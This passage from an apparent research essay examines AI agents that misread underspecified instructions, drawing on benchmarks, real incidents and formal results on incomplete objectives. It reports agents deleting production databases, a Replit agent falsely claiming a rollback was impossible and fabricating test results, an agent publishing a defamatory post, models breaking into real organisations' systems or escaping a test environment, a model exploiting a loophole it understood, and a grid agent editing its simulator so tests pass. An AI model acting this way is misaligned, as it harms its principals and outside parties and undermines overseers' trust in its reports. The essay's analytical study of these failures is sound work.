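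|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was unclear, agents mostly left the work unfinished. When the context was unclear, they used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) because they had to search for the right source, about 181,000 per run compared with 107,000 under full instructions. Agents with missing constraints finished slightly more often than those with full instructions, but every run that finished broke at least one restriction.

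The 4.7% is less damning in light of what the agents were told. One task was to find three meeting times and draft an invitation. The full version forbade the agent to open protected profiles or "validation packets", and the description of the packet tool warned that it exposed protected credentials and was not needed. The version with the missing constraint omitted both the rule and the warning. It described the tool as a way to get "the complete validation packet for this task" and told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful. An agent that opened the packet still failed the compliance check.

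A careful person could have made the same mistake, so figures like 4.7% don't show that agents disregard restrictions. In the full version, which stated the rule, the same agents complied 98.7% of the time.

The comparison shows that these agents treated an available tool as a permitted one unless told otherwise. A principal who leaves out a restriction because it seems obvious can't count on the agent to infer it, and may have no way of noticing when the agent breaks it. In the task on website logs, DeepSeek-v4 Pro produced identical reports in all 12 runs the researchers compared, although it had opened confidential security material in some of them.

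The version with the ambiguous constraint is a fairer test of judgement. In the meeting task, it told agents not to retrieve material that was clearly secret, but described the packet as something "used to complete the final submission", so agents had to decide whether the rule covered it. Agents complied in 46.6% of runs across all tasks of this type. The tool description was misleading here too, so the figure partly measures how readily agents believe such descriptions.

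Success with complete instructions did not reliably predict success with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but the lowest two on average when they were incomplete. The order of the models stayed the same when the researchers estimated what would have happened if each question had been answered, so the GPT models did not rank lowest merely because they sensibly stopped to ask.

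A general warning can help where a specific rule is missing. Jia and colleagues tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios, using two different introductions. In one, they told the agent that it was trusted to work independently within normal limits. In the other, they told it that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited and that it should pay attention to the risks of its own actions. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most risk categories. However, a simulated user pressed the agent to cut corners in these scenarios, so many of the failures were probably not honest misunderstandings. A warning that helps an agent resist pressure may help less when the agent doesn't realise it is about to break a rule.

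### When the agent can ask

Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, so the paper estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, *AM-Bench* replaced the outcome of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the same task. This is a generous assumption, because it supposes that one question brings out all the missing information. The replacement also removes any violation the agent committed before asking.

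Even so, the estimated gains were very uneven. Success rose by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but by only 3.2 when the constraint was missing. A missing goal leaves an obvious gap in the instructions. In one run, an agent that had to set up a shared folder read the policy, then asked which permissions to configure and what the final step was. When an agent has a clear job and working tools, no such gap prompts it to ask, and the agents in *AM-Bench* rarely asked when the constraints were unclear.

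Agents that stopped did not always ask for information. When the goal was missing, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness broke no rule but left the task unfinished in 112 of 141 runs. It asked for information in only 55 of those, so in the other 57 the user would have received neither the result nor a question.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took long tasks from three existing test sets, removed one or two pieces of information from each, and ran agents with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user was a language model that had been given the original instruction. It answered questions about the missing pieces and otherwise told the agent to use its judgement. The figures below show how often a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts on MCP-Atlas, a test set in which agents choose among many software tools.

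| Model | Full instruction | Incomplete, could not ask | Incomplete, could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The drop from 100% to about half is weak evidence of how vague instructions affect agents in general. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could do with full instructions, which is why those three start at 100%. They also chose the incomplete versions so that half were ones that agents had failed every time in a trial. The recovery in the fourth column is more informative. When the models could ask questions, they regained about half or a little more of what they had lost, but none returned to its original score.

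Part of the remaining gap came from poor questions. The most common fault was asking several things at once. A language model reviewed the questions and judged that the agent had asked too little in 26% of all trials with questions, and in 48% of those where the agent then failed the task.

Asking more questions did not always improve results. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and gained nothing, but it had scored 79% without help. It may have done so well alone because code often contains clues to the missing instructions. On a set of simulated office tasks, no model gained more than seven points from asking.

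Agents also adjusted how often they asked questions based on what they were told about the user. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was in a live session, waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124. Its average progress through the tasks improved by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The agent got about two-thirds of the improvement with about half as many questions, which suggests that it had some sense of which questions mattered.

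The two studies seem to differ on whether a vague detail is worse than a missing one. Pu and colleagues noticed that phrases like "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, while a missing detail could prompt them to ask. In *AM-Bench*, missing information always produced less success than ambiguous information, but nobody replied to the agents. In the estimates that assume a reply, the order reverses for goals, with 36.6% success when the goal was missing and 31.6% when it was ambiguous. A missing detail seems to do less harm than a vague one if the agent notices that it is missing and somebody is there to supply it. Constraints don't follow this pattern, because nothing in the instructions shows that a rule is missing.

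*LHAW* measures task failure, not damage. An agent that submits the wrong report and one that deletes the wrong database would both count as failures. Pu and colleagues saw agents cut corners and remove restrictions while reading through the runs, but they give no figures.

Some actions need the user's approval even when the agent understands exactly what to do. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests for this in a simulated set of everyday apps. It alters tasks that an agent could once complete alone, so that some lack information, some are impossible, and some require permission. The agent has to recognize which situation it is in and talk to a simulated user accordingly. The best system completed 48.6% of the 516 individual tasks and 30.2% of whole scenarios. These rates reflect three different skills as well as ordinary errors in using the apps, so they don't measure how often an agent would act without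 permission.

### When the surroundings leave something out

A complete instruction does not prevent mistakes if the agent's tools leave out something important. Suppose a database's owner writes "Delete test-main if nobody has used it this month", and the agent checks the connection log. The entries it receives are accurate, but a connection from last night is missing. The agent understands the instruction but deletes the database because it wrongly believes nobody has used it this month.

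*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with ten models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers wrote 300 pairs of business tasks, such as payments, bookings and file sharing. The two tasks in each pair have the same request and tools but differ in one fact. For example, a payment may be under the authorisation limit in one task and over it in the other. The researchers then removed facts like the limit from everything the agent's ordinary tools returned, so repeated lookups couldn't reveal them. In some runs, they also provided an audit tool that would supply the missing facts if the agent chose to use it.

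To get full credit in this test, an agent had to consult the audit tool, then stop in the forbidden case of each pair and go ahead in the permitted one. The test needs both cases because an agent could avoid every forbidden payment by refusing all payments, or serve every legitimate customer by approving all of them.

Access to the audit tool reduced forbidden actions for all ten models, but some models didn't use it consistently, and some got the missing facts and still acted wrongly. The model that best resisted acting on incomplete facts was not the one that used the audit tool best. Some models with high completion rates, including Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, also carried out many forbidden actions when they had all the facts from the start, so better information would have solved only part of the problem for them.

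UnderSpecBench counted agents that stopped short of acting as avoiding an overstep, but never as safe successes. Haiku's lower overstep rate therefore doesn't show whether it would have acted correctly once its questions were answered. A follow-up in the style of Zhang and colleagues could show which of those questions led to the right deletion and which only delayed a wrong one.

### When the agent knows what the principal meant

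All of these tests withhold information from the agent, so it may make mistakes because it lacks that information. Other tests state the restriction openly and give the agent a reason to break it.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents in 40 scenarios, each a multi-step task on a computer's command line. In every scenario, an explicit ethical, legal or safety rule conflicts with a performance target. Each scenario has two versions. In the "mandated" version, the agent's instructions include the harmful action. In the "incentivized" version, they don't, but the agent can meet its target more easily by breaking the rule.

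In a mandated version of the server example, the owner might tell the agent, "Free half the disk by tonight, and delete the customer archive to do it", although company policy is to keep customer records. In an incentivized version, she would only tell it that she will judge it by how much space it frees. If the agent deletes archive-old, it has obeyed a bad order in the first version and put the stated objective above a rule it had read in the second. Neither is a misreading, unless the agent failed to see that the rule covered the archive.

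Comparing the two versions helps separate violations due to obedience from those due to a target, a difference that a single overall violation rate would hide. But the benchmark relies on language models to judge from the record of a run whether a violation was intentional. Its researchers say it can be used to compare models, or versions of the same model, but not to estimate how often agents cause harm in real use.

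Researchers can test more directly whether a model understands a request that it then twists. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many of some object, such as gold rings, as they could, but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of them. Anyone who asks for "some rings" almost certainly wants more than one. A model that hands over a single ring has found a loophole, since it can claim to have complied.

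The researchers separately asked the models whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Of the 14 models, 11 answered correctly every time. Llama 3.1 70B, one of those 11, still gave away only one object in 318 of 480 trials. In one of those trials, it wrote that "some" was ambiguous and that a single pencil would satisfy the user while letting it keep the rest. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly. Neither gave away more when it had 10,000 objects instead of 10, or when the objects were cheap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the others gave more than one.

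A harder version used a card game whose rules contained both "and" and "or" without a comma, as in "diamond-shaped and has a white background or has a letter H". A player can group the words in two ways, which give different scores. The researchers swapped the scores in half of the games, so that a model that always grouped the words the same way would get an average result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better by changing its interpretation to suit the score, though far from every time.

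The evidence that models knew the intended meaning is weaker here. The researchers only asked them whether the opponent would prefer the model to score fewer points. That is true of any game, so the answer doesn't show whether the models knew what the rule meant. A version about tax law had a similar flaw. Many models thought the government wanted them to pay less tax, so a low tax bill didn't conflict with what they took the government to want.

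The ring experiment is better evidence, but it does not show a hidden goal, because the aim of keeping the rings came from the system prompt. This is the text in which a business or developer sets a model's task before the user arrives. The business or developer is a principal too, and Llama arguably read the prompt correctly, since "keep as many as you can, but comply with the user" sounds like a request to give away as little as possible. The user lost out even though the model had understood her.

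Choi and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. Their method is still useful because it checks what the model thinks the user wants as well as what it does. The program that scored UnderSpecBench only compared the system before and after each run, so it would have given the same score to an agent that misunderstood "the old one" and an agent that understood it but deliberately chose another object. Those tasks gave the agents no competing goal, so honest guessing is the likelier explanation, but asking the agents separately which object the user meant would have tested this.

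## Incidents in which agents exceeded what was meant

After a real accident, nobody can rerun the agent with a clearer instruction to see whether it behaves better. Investigators have logs, accounts from the people harmed, statements from companies with reputations to protect, and often the agent's own explanation. That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model questioned afterward writes a plausible answer based on the session record and the wording of the question, and this answer may have little to do with what caused the action.

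The well-known cases are also a skewed sample. People post about the database an agent destroyed but rarely about deletions that went as planned, so these cases cannot show how often such failures happen. They are useful for finding out what went wrong and whether a better instruction would have prevented it.

### A staging task at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one customers relied on, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test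 changes before releasing them.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for managing web domains, and he says he didn't know that it also allowed deletions. A single command deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with its backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

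The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive restored it within 30 minutes of finding out. The outage itself lasted longer, since Crane was still waiting for an answer more than 30 hours after the deletion. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours before making them final, but the command the agent used took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since added the same delay to that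 command.

Crane's account describes the task without quoting the prompt, but it is clear enough that he wanted the agent to finish the staging work and leave the live data alone. Ji and colleagues cite the case as an example of underspecification, because the user meant to confine the agent to staging but the instruction did not enforce that limit.

The agent's own explanation suggests a different cause. It wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If so, the agent already believed it was staying within staging, and telling it to stay there would not have saved the database. It was wrong about how the storage was set up, which it could have looked up.

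Whatever one makes of that explanation, the agent also misread its task. By Crane's account, nobody had asked it to delete anything. It treated a routine job as permission to destroy a storage volume, using a token that Crane had created for another purpose. This would have been over-inference even if the volume had held only test data. A human contractor who met the same fault could hardly have thought that the job included erasing a disk.

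Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession because it lists safety rules the agent broke. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so a very literal reader could conclude the rule didn't apply, although its purpose plainly did. The agent connected the rule to the deletion when Crane asked why it had deleted the data, but we can't tell from the confession whether it considered the rule beforehand. An agent can make a clumsy attempt to clear an error without having a hidden goal, although Railway's chief executive called this one a "rogue customer AI".

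### A code freeze on Replit

Nine months earlier, an AI agent had erased another database despite a much more explicit instruction. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a web app with the agent of the coding platform Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports his claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with it for nine days, told it to "freeze" the code (make no changes to it), and came back to find that it had erased his database of business contacts. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* puts the loss at records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

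Lemkin got the data back. The agent had told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible, but Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, describes a rollback that reverses database changes as well as code edits.

The agent was wrong about the rollback, a documented feature of its own platform, which is a good reason to distrust its other statements about the incident, including its account of why it deleted the database. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported its apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part". Lemkin's question also contained much of the answer. Tom's Hardware quotes him asking whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and a model can agree with every part of such a question.

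If the reports are right, the agent probably did not misread its instructions. In a post that Geeks Around Globe reproduces, Lemkin complained that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes", so the agent had not obeyed the freeze even if it took "code freeze" literally, as a rule about code but not data. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page also mentions fabricated test results and fake data, which a misunderstanding about the freeze would not explain.

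Another possibility is that the model could no longer see the order when it acted. This reportedly happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, whose agent deleted emails from her inbox after she had explicitly told it not to. *Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?*, an essay mainly about another incident, attributes the deletions to the loss of her order during context compaction, in which a harness shortens a long session to fit the amount of text the model can read. An agent that has lost an order this way neither misreads nor defies it, and clearer wording would help only if the harness preserved it.

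Lemkin's project had run long enough that it is worth checking whether the model still had the freeze instruction when it deleted the contacts. A record of the exact text the model received before the deletion would show this. If the freeze was in that text, the agent disregarded an order it had, like the agent that kept freeing storage after learning that the owner needed test-main. It would still be unclear what Lemkin's agent was trying to achieve by deleting the contacts.

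### A persona file and a rejected contribution

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. Willison (2026) notes that the agent had also picked a task labelled "Good first issue". The project keeps such tasks for new human contributors to learn on.

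The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on its own. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, and to blog about its work. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of a few words, such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and called the project a social experiment.

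The agent's personality came from a plain-English file named SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to let humans or AI bully it. *Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?* uses Gabriel's categories to argue that the agent was aligned with its instructions but not with its operator's intentions.

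The claim about instructions goes too far. The same file includes the instruction "Don't be an asshole" under the heading "The Only Real Rule". A personal attack with invented claims breaks that rule on any ordinary reading, even though it is consistent with the file's combative lines.

If the operator's account is true, the agent misread its instructions. The operator wanted it to contribute useful code, and it treated a routine refusal as bullying that it ought to resist. No reasonable employee would take "respond how you want" as permission to defame a stranger, even though the words literally allow it. The operator was still careless to tell an unsupervised agent to push back against people, and should have expected it to start some fights.

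The account may not be true. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. If the operator ordered the attack, the agent understood a bad order and carried it out.

Activity records that Shambaugh collected show that the account worked continuously for 59 hours, acting at regular intervals day and night, and published the post eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent it messages during that time. The agent later commented that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack. Shambaugh advises against relying heavily on this comment, in which the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

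It is also unclear who wrote the persona. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator does not know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared or changed. If the agent added them, it was partly following its own instructions. The error would then have begun before the dispute with Shambaugh, when the agent decided what sort of character its operator wanted.

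Of all these cases, this one comes closest to an agent serving a wish that its principal would disown. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it, and the operator may also have partly enjoyed the drama. But this interest is evident only from what the operator did afterwards, and the agent could have answered a refusal politely in many ways, so the vague permission is poor evidence that the operator had wanted a fight.

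The agent apologised, and according to *Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?* the operator took the post down at Shambaugh's request. But a reputation is harder to restore than a database, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that roughly a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed AI-generated quotations to Shambaugh, and apologised for it.

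### Simulated targets that were real

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had done something similar (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests.

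The review found break-ins at real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It counted only those break-ins, and the task in every test was to break in, so this rate doesn't measure how often agents misread ordinary requests. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything, which suggests that other incidents of this kind could go unreported.

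The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where they could look. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

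So the models' own principal had given them false information about their targets. By Anthropic's account, its models used a connection that was already open. Fortune (2026) reported that they "broke out" of an isolated environment, but that better describes OpenAI's models, which exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Anthropic's models were meant to attack only the fictional systems, but they attacked real ones because they believed everything they could reach belonged to the exercise. A careful person with the same prompt might have made the same mistake at first, because such exercises often include realistic details.

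The models differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real.

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It entered the systems of a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data | It recognised that the systems were real and continued |
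| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | It published harmful software in a public registry, 15 real systems ran it, and the model then used stolen credentials to enter one security company's systems | It suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea |
| An internal research model, in one run | It could not reach its fictional target, searched for others and broke into a company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

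The research model's behaviour is consistent with an honest misreading, because it stopped once it learned that the machine belonged to somebody outside the exercise. The mistaken agent on the owner's server likewise leaves test-main alone once it learns about the nightly work. Anthropic would still have preferred the research model to stop sooner.

Mythos 5's mistake is harder to excuse. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the software would not be acceptable if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, and never reconsidered. To publish the software, it first had to obtain an email address and register an account, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. This counts as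 a misreading because the model acted on a false belief, but it was unreasonable by the standard of agency law, which judges an interpretation by what the agent had notice of. Gemini made a similar mistake in the shutdown tests when it treated a plain notice as part of a puzzle.

In two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which is still a misreading, though a convenient one. Anthropic gives this explanation for every run in which a model recognised a real system and carried on, but its description of the incident attributes the reasoning to only those two runs. In the other two, the model may have known that it was attacking an outsider and prioritised capturing the flag. It would then have resembled the agent that pursues its stated objective whatever the owner wants.

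These diagnoses depend on what the models wrote while they were working. These notes are better evidence than the PocketOS confession, because nobody had yet accused the model of anything, but they may still leave out what drove its behaviour. Anthropic reports no evidence that any model pursued a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. It cautions that the three sequences of events were not a controlled comparison, so the newest model's better response is only weak evidence of progress.

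Anthropic said it was working with two of the organisations to repair the damage and was still trying to reach the third. To protect the organisations, it planned to release only a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run at first. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR would have access to all the transcripts, including those of the two unexplained Opus runs.

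## How serious misreading is compared with serving unendorsed preferences

A misreading can cost a company its database or lead an agent to attack an outside organisation. Those incidents don't show whether misreading tends to do more or less harm than serving unendorsed preferences. It is tempting to think of misreading as the milder of the two, a kind of clumsiness that better wording would fix. The argument that it is often just as serious has four premises:

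- Harm depends on what the agent does, wherever its error came from.
- A misreading can lead to any act within the agent's power.
- A principal who sincerely wants what she asked for has no inner conflict to warn her.
- Many copies of one agent can make the same mistake.

### What the premises support

If an agent deletes archive-old, the owner loses the same customer records whether the name misled the agent or the agent sensed that she half-wished them gone. The premise about harm is right about this direct damage, but it leaves out harm that depends on the cause. An agent that acts on the owner's grudge against Tom may strengthen the grudge, and she may find it worse to learn that her agent acted on a wish she was hiding than that it misunderstood a word. The premise also compares single acts, so it shows only that a misreading can do as much harm as serving an unendorsed preference, not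 that it usually does.

An agent could in principle misread an instruction in many ways, but the words and context make many of them unlikely. An agent told to delete old test databases, for example, is very unlikely to conclude that the owner wants to close the company's bank account. Misreading can still lead to a wider range of actions than serving unendorsed preferences, because an agent that serves unendorsed preferences does only what some part of the principal wants. An agent that misreads the instruction could delete test-main, which no part of the owner wants. In both cases, the agent's permissions limit what it can do.

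Inner conflict might make a principal hesitate before she gives an order. The owner feels no unease about deleting test-2024, so she has no reason to watch the agent while it works. But unease is an unreliable safeguard, since most people in the die-roll experiment set the dial towards profit despite any discomfort they felt. The owner's sincerity also helps afterwards, because no part of her wants to defend the loss of test-main and she objects as soon as she sees it.

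A human assistant with an odd idea of what "old" means affects one employer, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model. If the model tends to read "old" as "created long ago", it endangers every old database those companies still use. The copies will not all fail, because their servers, logs and instructions differ. A developer can also correct the habit in every copy. Copying makes serving unendorsed preferences worse too, since one recommendation algorithm can appeal to the same impulse in everyone who uses it.

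These premises show that the two failures can be equally bad. Whether misreading is *often* as serious also depends on how often it leads to extreme acts, and a mathematical result gives one reason to expect such acts.

### When an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it is harmful to pursue an objective that omits part of what a person values. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as free storage and preserved data, and make five assumptions:

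- The person values every attribute, and more of each is always better.
- Resources are limited, so gaining more of one attribute eventually means losing some of another.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
- The stated objective counts only some of the attributes, and it rises whenever one of those rises.
- The agent pushes the stated objective as high as it will go and has no other connection to what the person wants.

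They prove that if the agent's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

A small example shows how this affects the owner. Let *x* be the percentage of her storage that is free and *y* the percentage that holds data, so *x* + *y* = 100. She values both, and each extra point of either matters less to her the more of it she already has. A natural logarithm has this property, so let the true value be

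$$V = \ln x + \ln y$$

The stated objective counts only *x*.

| Free storage, *x* | Data kept, *y* | True value, *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

An extra point of *x* is worth about 1/*x* to her, and an extra point of *y* about 1/*y*. At the start, a point of free storage is worth four times as much as a point of data, so the agent's first deletions help her. When *x* reaches 50, the two are worth the same. When *x* reaches 99, a point of data is worth 99 times as much as a point of free storage, and the agent is still deleting. She is better off than at the start while *x* is between 20 and 80, and worse off above 80. The agent's own measure rises with every deletion, so it doesn't show when further deletions start to hurt her.

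The final loss depends on how small *y* can get. If at least 0.01% of the storage has to hold data, the value ends at about 0, but if *y* can get arbitrarily close to zero, the value falls without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an omitted attribute can reach its minimum without doing much harm. If the owner cared only about the total *x* + *y*, for example, the value would stay at 100 however much the agent deleted. Their main theorem therefore gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective is certain to eventually take the person below a given level of value: moving far enough in any direction always makes the world either impossible or worse than that level, and some omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind they consider, so choosing better attributes to count doesn't prevent the loss. The logarithmic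 example meets these conditions because of diminishing returns, which are common in what people value.

### Other results on imperfect objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents judged only by outcomes, under an objective that nobody updates. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid with instructions to reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

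Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a designer would have to supply an enormous amount of information to make such an objective safe for a very capable agent. The designer has to identify an acceptable outcome, which takes many bits, and many fallbacks, because the agent can't bring about most of the outcomes that anyone could describe. They guess that one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the fallbacks might number in the millions or billions. The main proof assumes that learning how much somebody values one outcome reveals nothing about how much they value any other. The paper relaxes this by letting an agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but people's values probably have far more structure than that.

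In this model, an incompetent agent is safe. An untrained agent acting at random on the grid can hardly get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. The same paper proves that an agent with suitably limited capability can improve on the starting point even with a crude objective, just as the storage agent helps the owner if something stops it at 50.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider how small an error can be and still allow a disaster. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. It agrees exactly with its designers about three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. If people regard no state of the world as perfect, an error about a single state is enough for a catastrophic version of the objective to exist.

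Cross and colleagues show that an agent could misjudge one setting in a way that ranks a train crash first, but they don't estimate how likely this is, and most misjudgements wouldn't have that result. They also report a criticism by Neth, who found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of objective. Cross and colleagues show that, under further conditions, an objective can also be catastrophic when it takes some account of everything a person values and is wrong only because it is too simple.

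The severity also depends on how often the measure makes large errors. Suppose an agent picks whichever option has the highest score, and each score is the option's true value plus an error. The top scorers are mostly good options if large errors are rare, but mostly options whose scores were inflated by error if large errors are common compared with large true values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak version of this problem, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong version, in which it becomes harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every imperfect measure turns harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce true value.

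### Whether these results apply to misreading

The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model resembles the one that keeps freeing storage regardless of what the owner wants. An agent that misreads "free up some storage" as "free up as much as possible" would start by doing the same thing. But it is trying to do what the owner wants, so it should stop when it notices it is about to delete something she needs. The theorem applies to a misreading only to the extent that the agent's interpretation omits something the owner cares about and the agent's other knowledge doesn't supply it.

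The model applies equally well to serving unendorsed preferences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with content recommendation, where the designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being but count only the first two. The total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and it ends in a loss whichever two of the four they count. A system that learns a person's impulsive wants from her clicks can omit what she would endorse, just as a system that misreads her instruction can omit what she took for granted. The mathematics supports the claim that the two failures are comparable, but not that either is worse.

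Most instructions are also bounded. "Delete the old test databases" is complete after at most three deletions, and the agent gains nothing by continuing. If the owner asked for 60% free storage instead of as much as possible, the agent in the example would stop at (60, 40), where the value is 7.78, and she would be better off than before. An agent that doesn't maximise anything is safer in the same way. Marklund and colleagues note that AI systems don't explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective once they are trained and in use, although some researchers worry that they behave as if they did. They also observe that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flaw in their objective were benign.

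But a limit on how much the agent deletes does not determine what it deletes. The 40% that survives could be old logs, with the customer records gone. At PocketOS, the agent was doing a routine task with a natural end, and it destroyed the company's live data with one command. An agent doesn't have to be a maximiser to misread an instruction severely, so the weaknesses of the formal result offer little reassurance to a principal whose agent has permission to delete things.

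### Correcting a misreading and keeping a bad habit

The best reason to think misreading is less serious is that it should end sooner. When the owner finds that test-main is gone, she complains, restores it if she can and changes the instruction. But suppose an agent serves an unendorsed preference. It has learned that she always opens reports of Tom's mistakes, so it sends her one every morning. She spends half an hour on each report and afterwards wishes she hadn't, but she keeps opening them, which gives the agent reason to continue.

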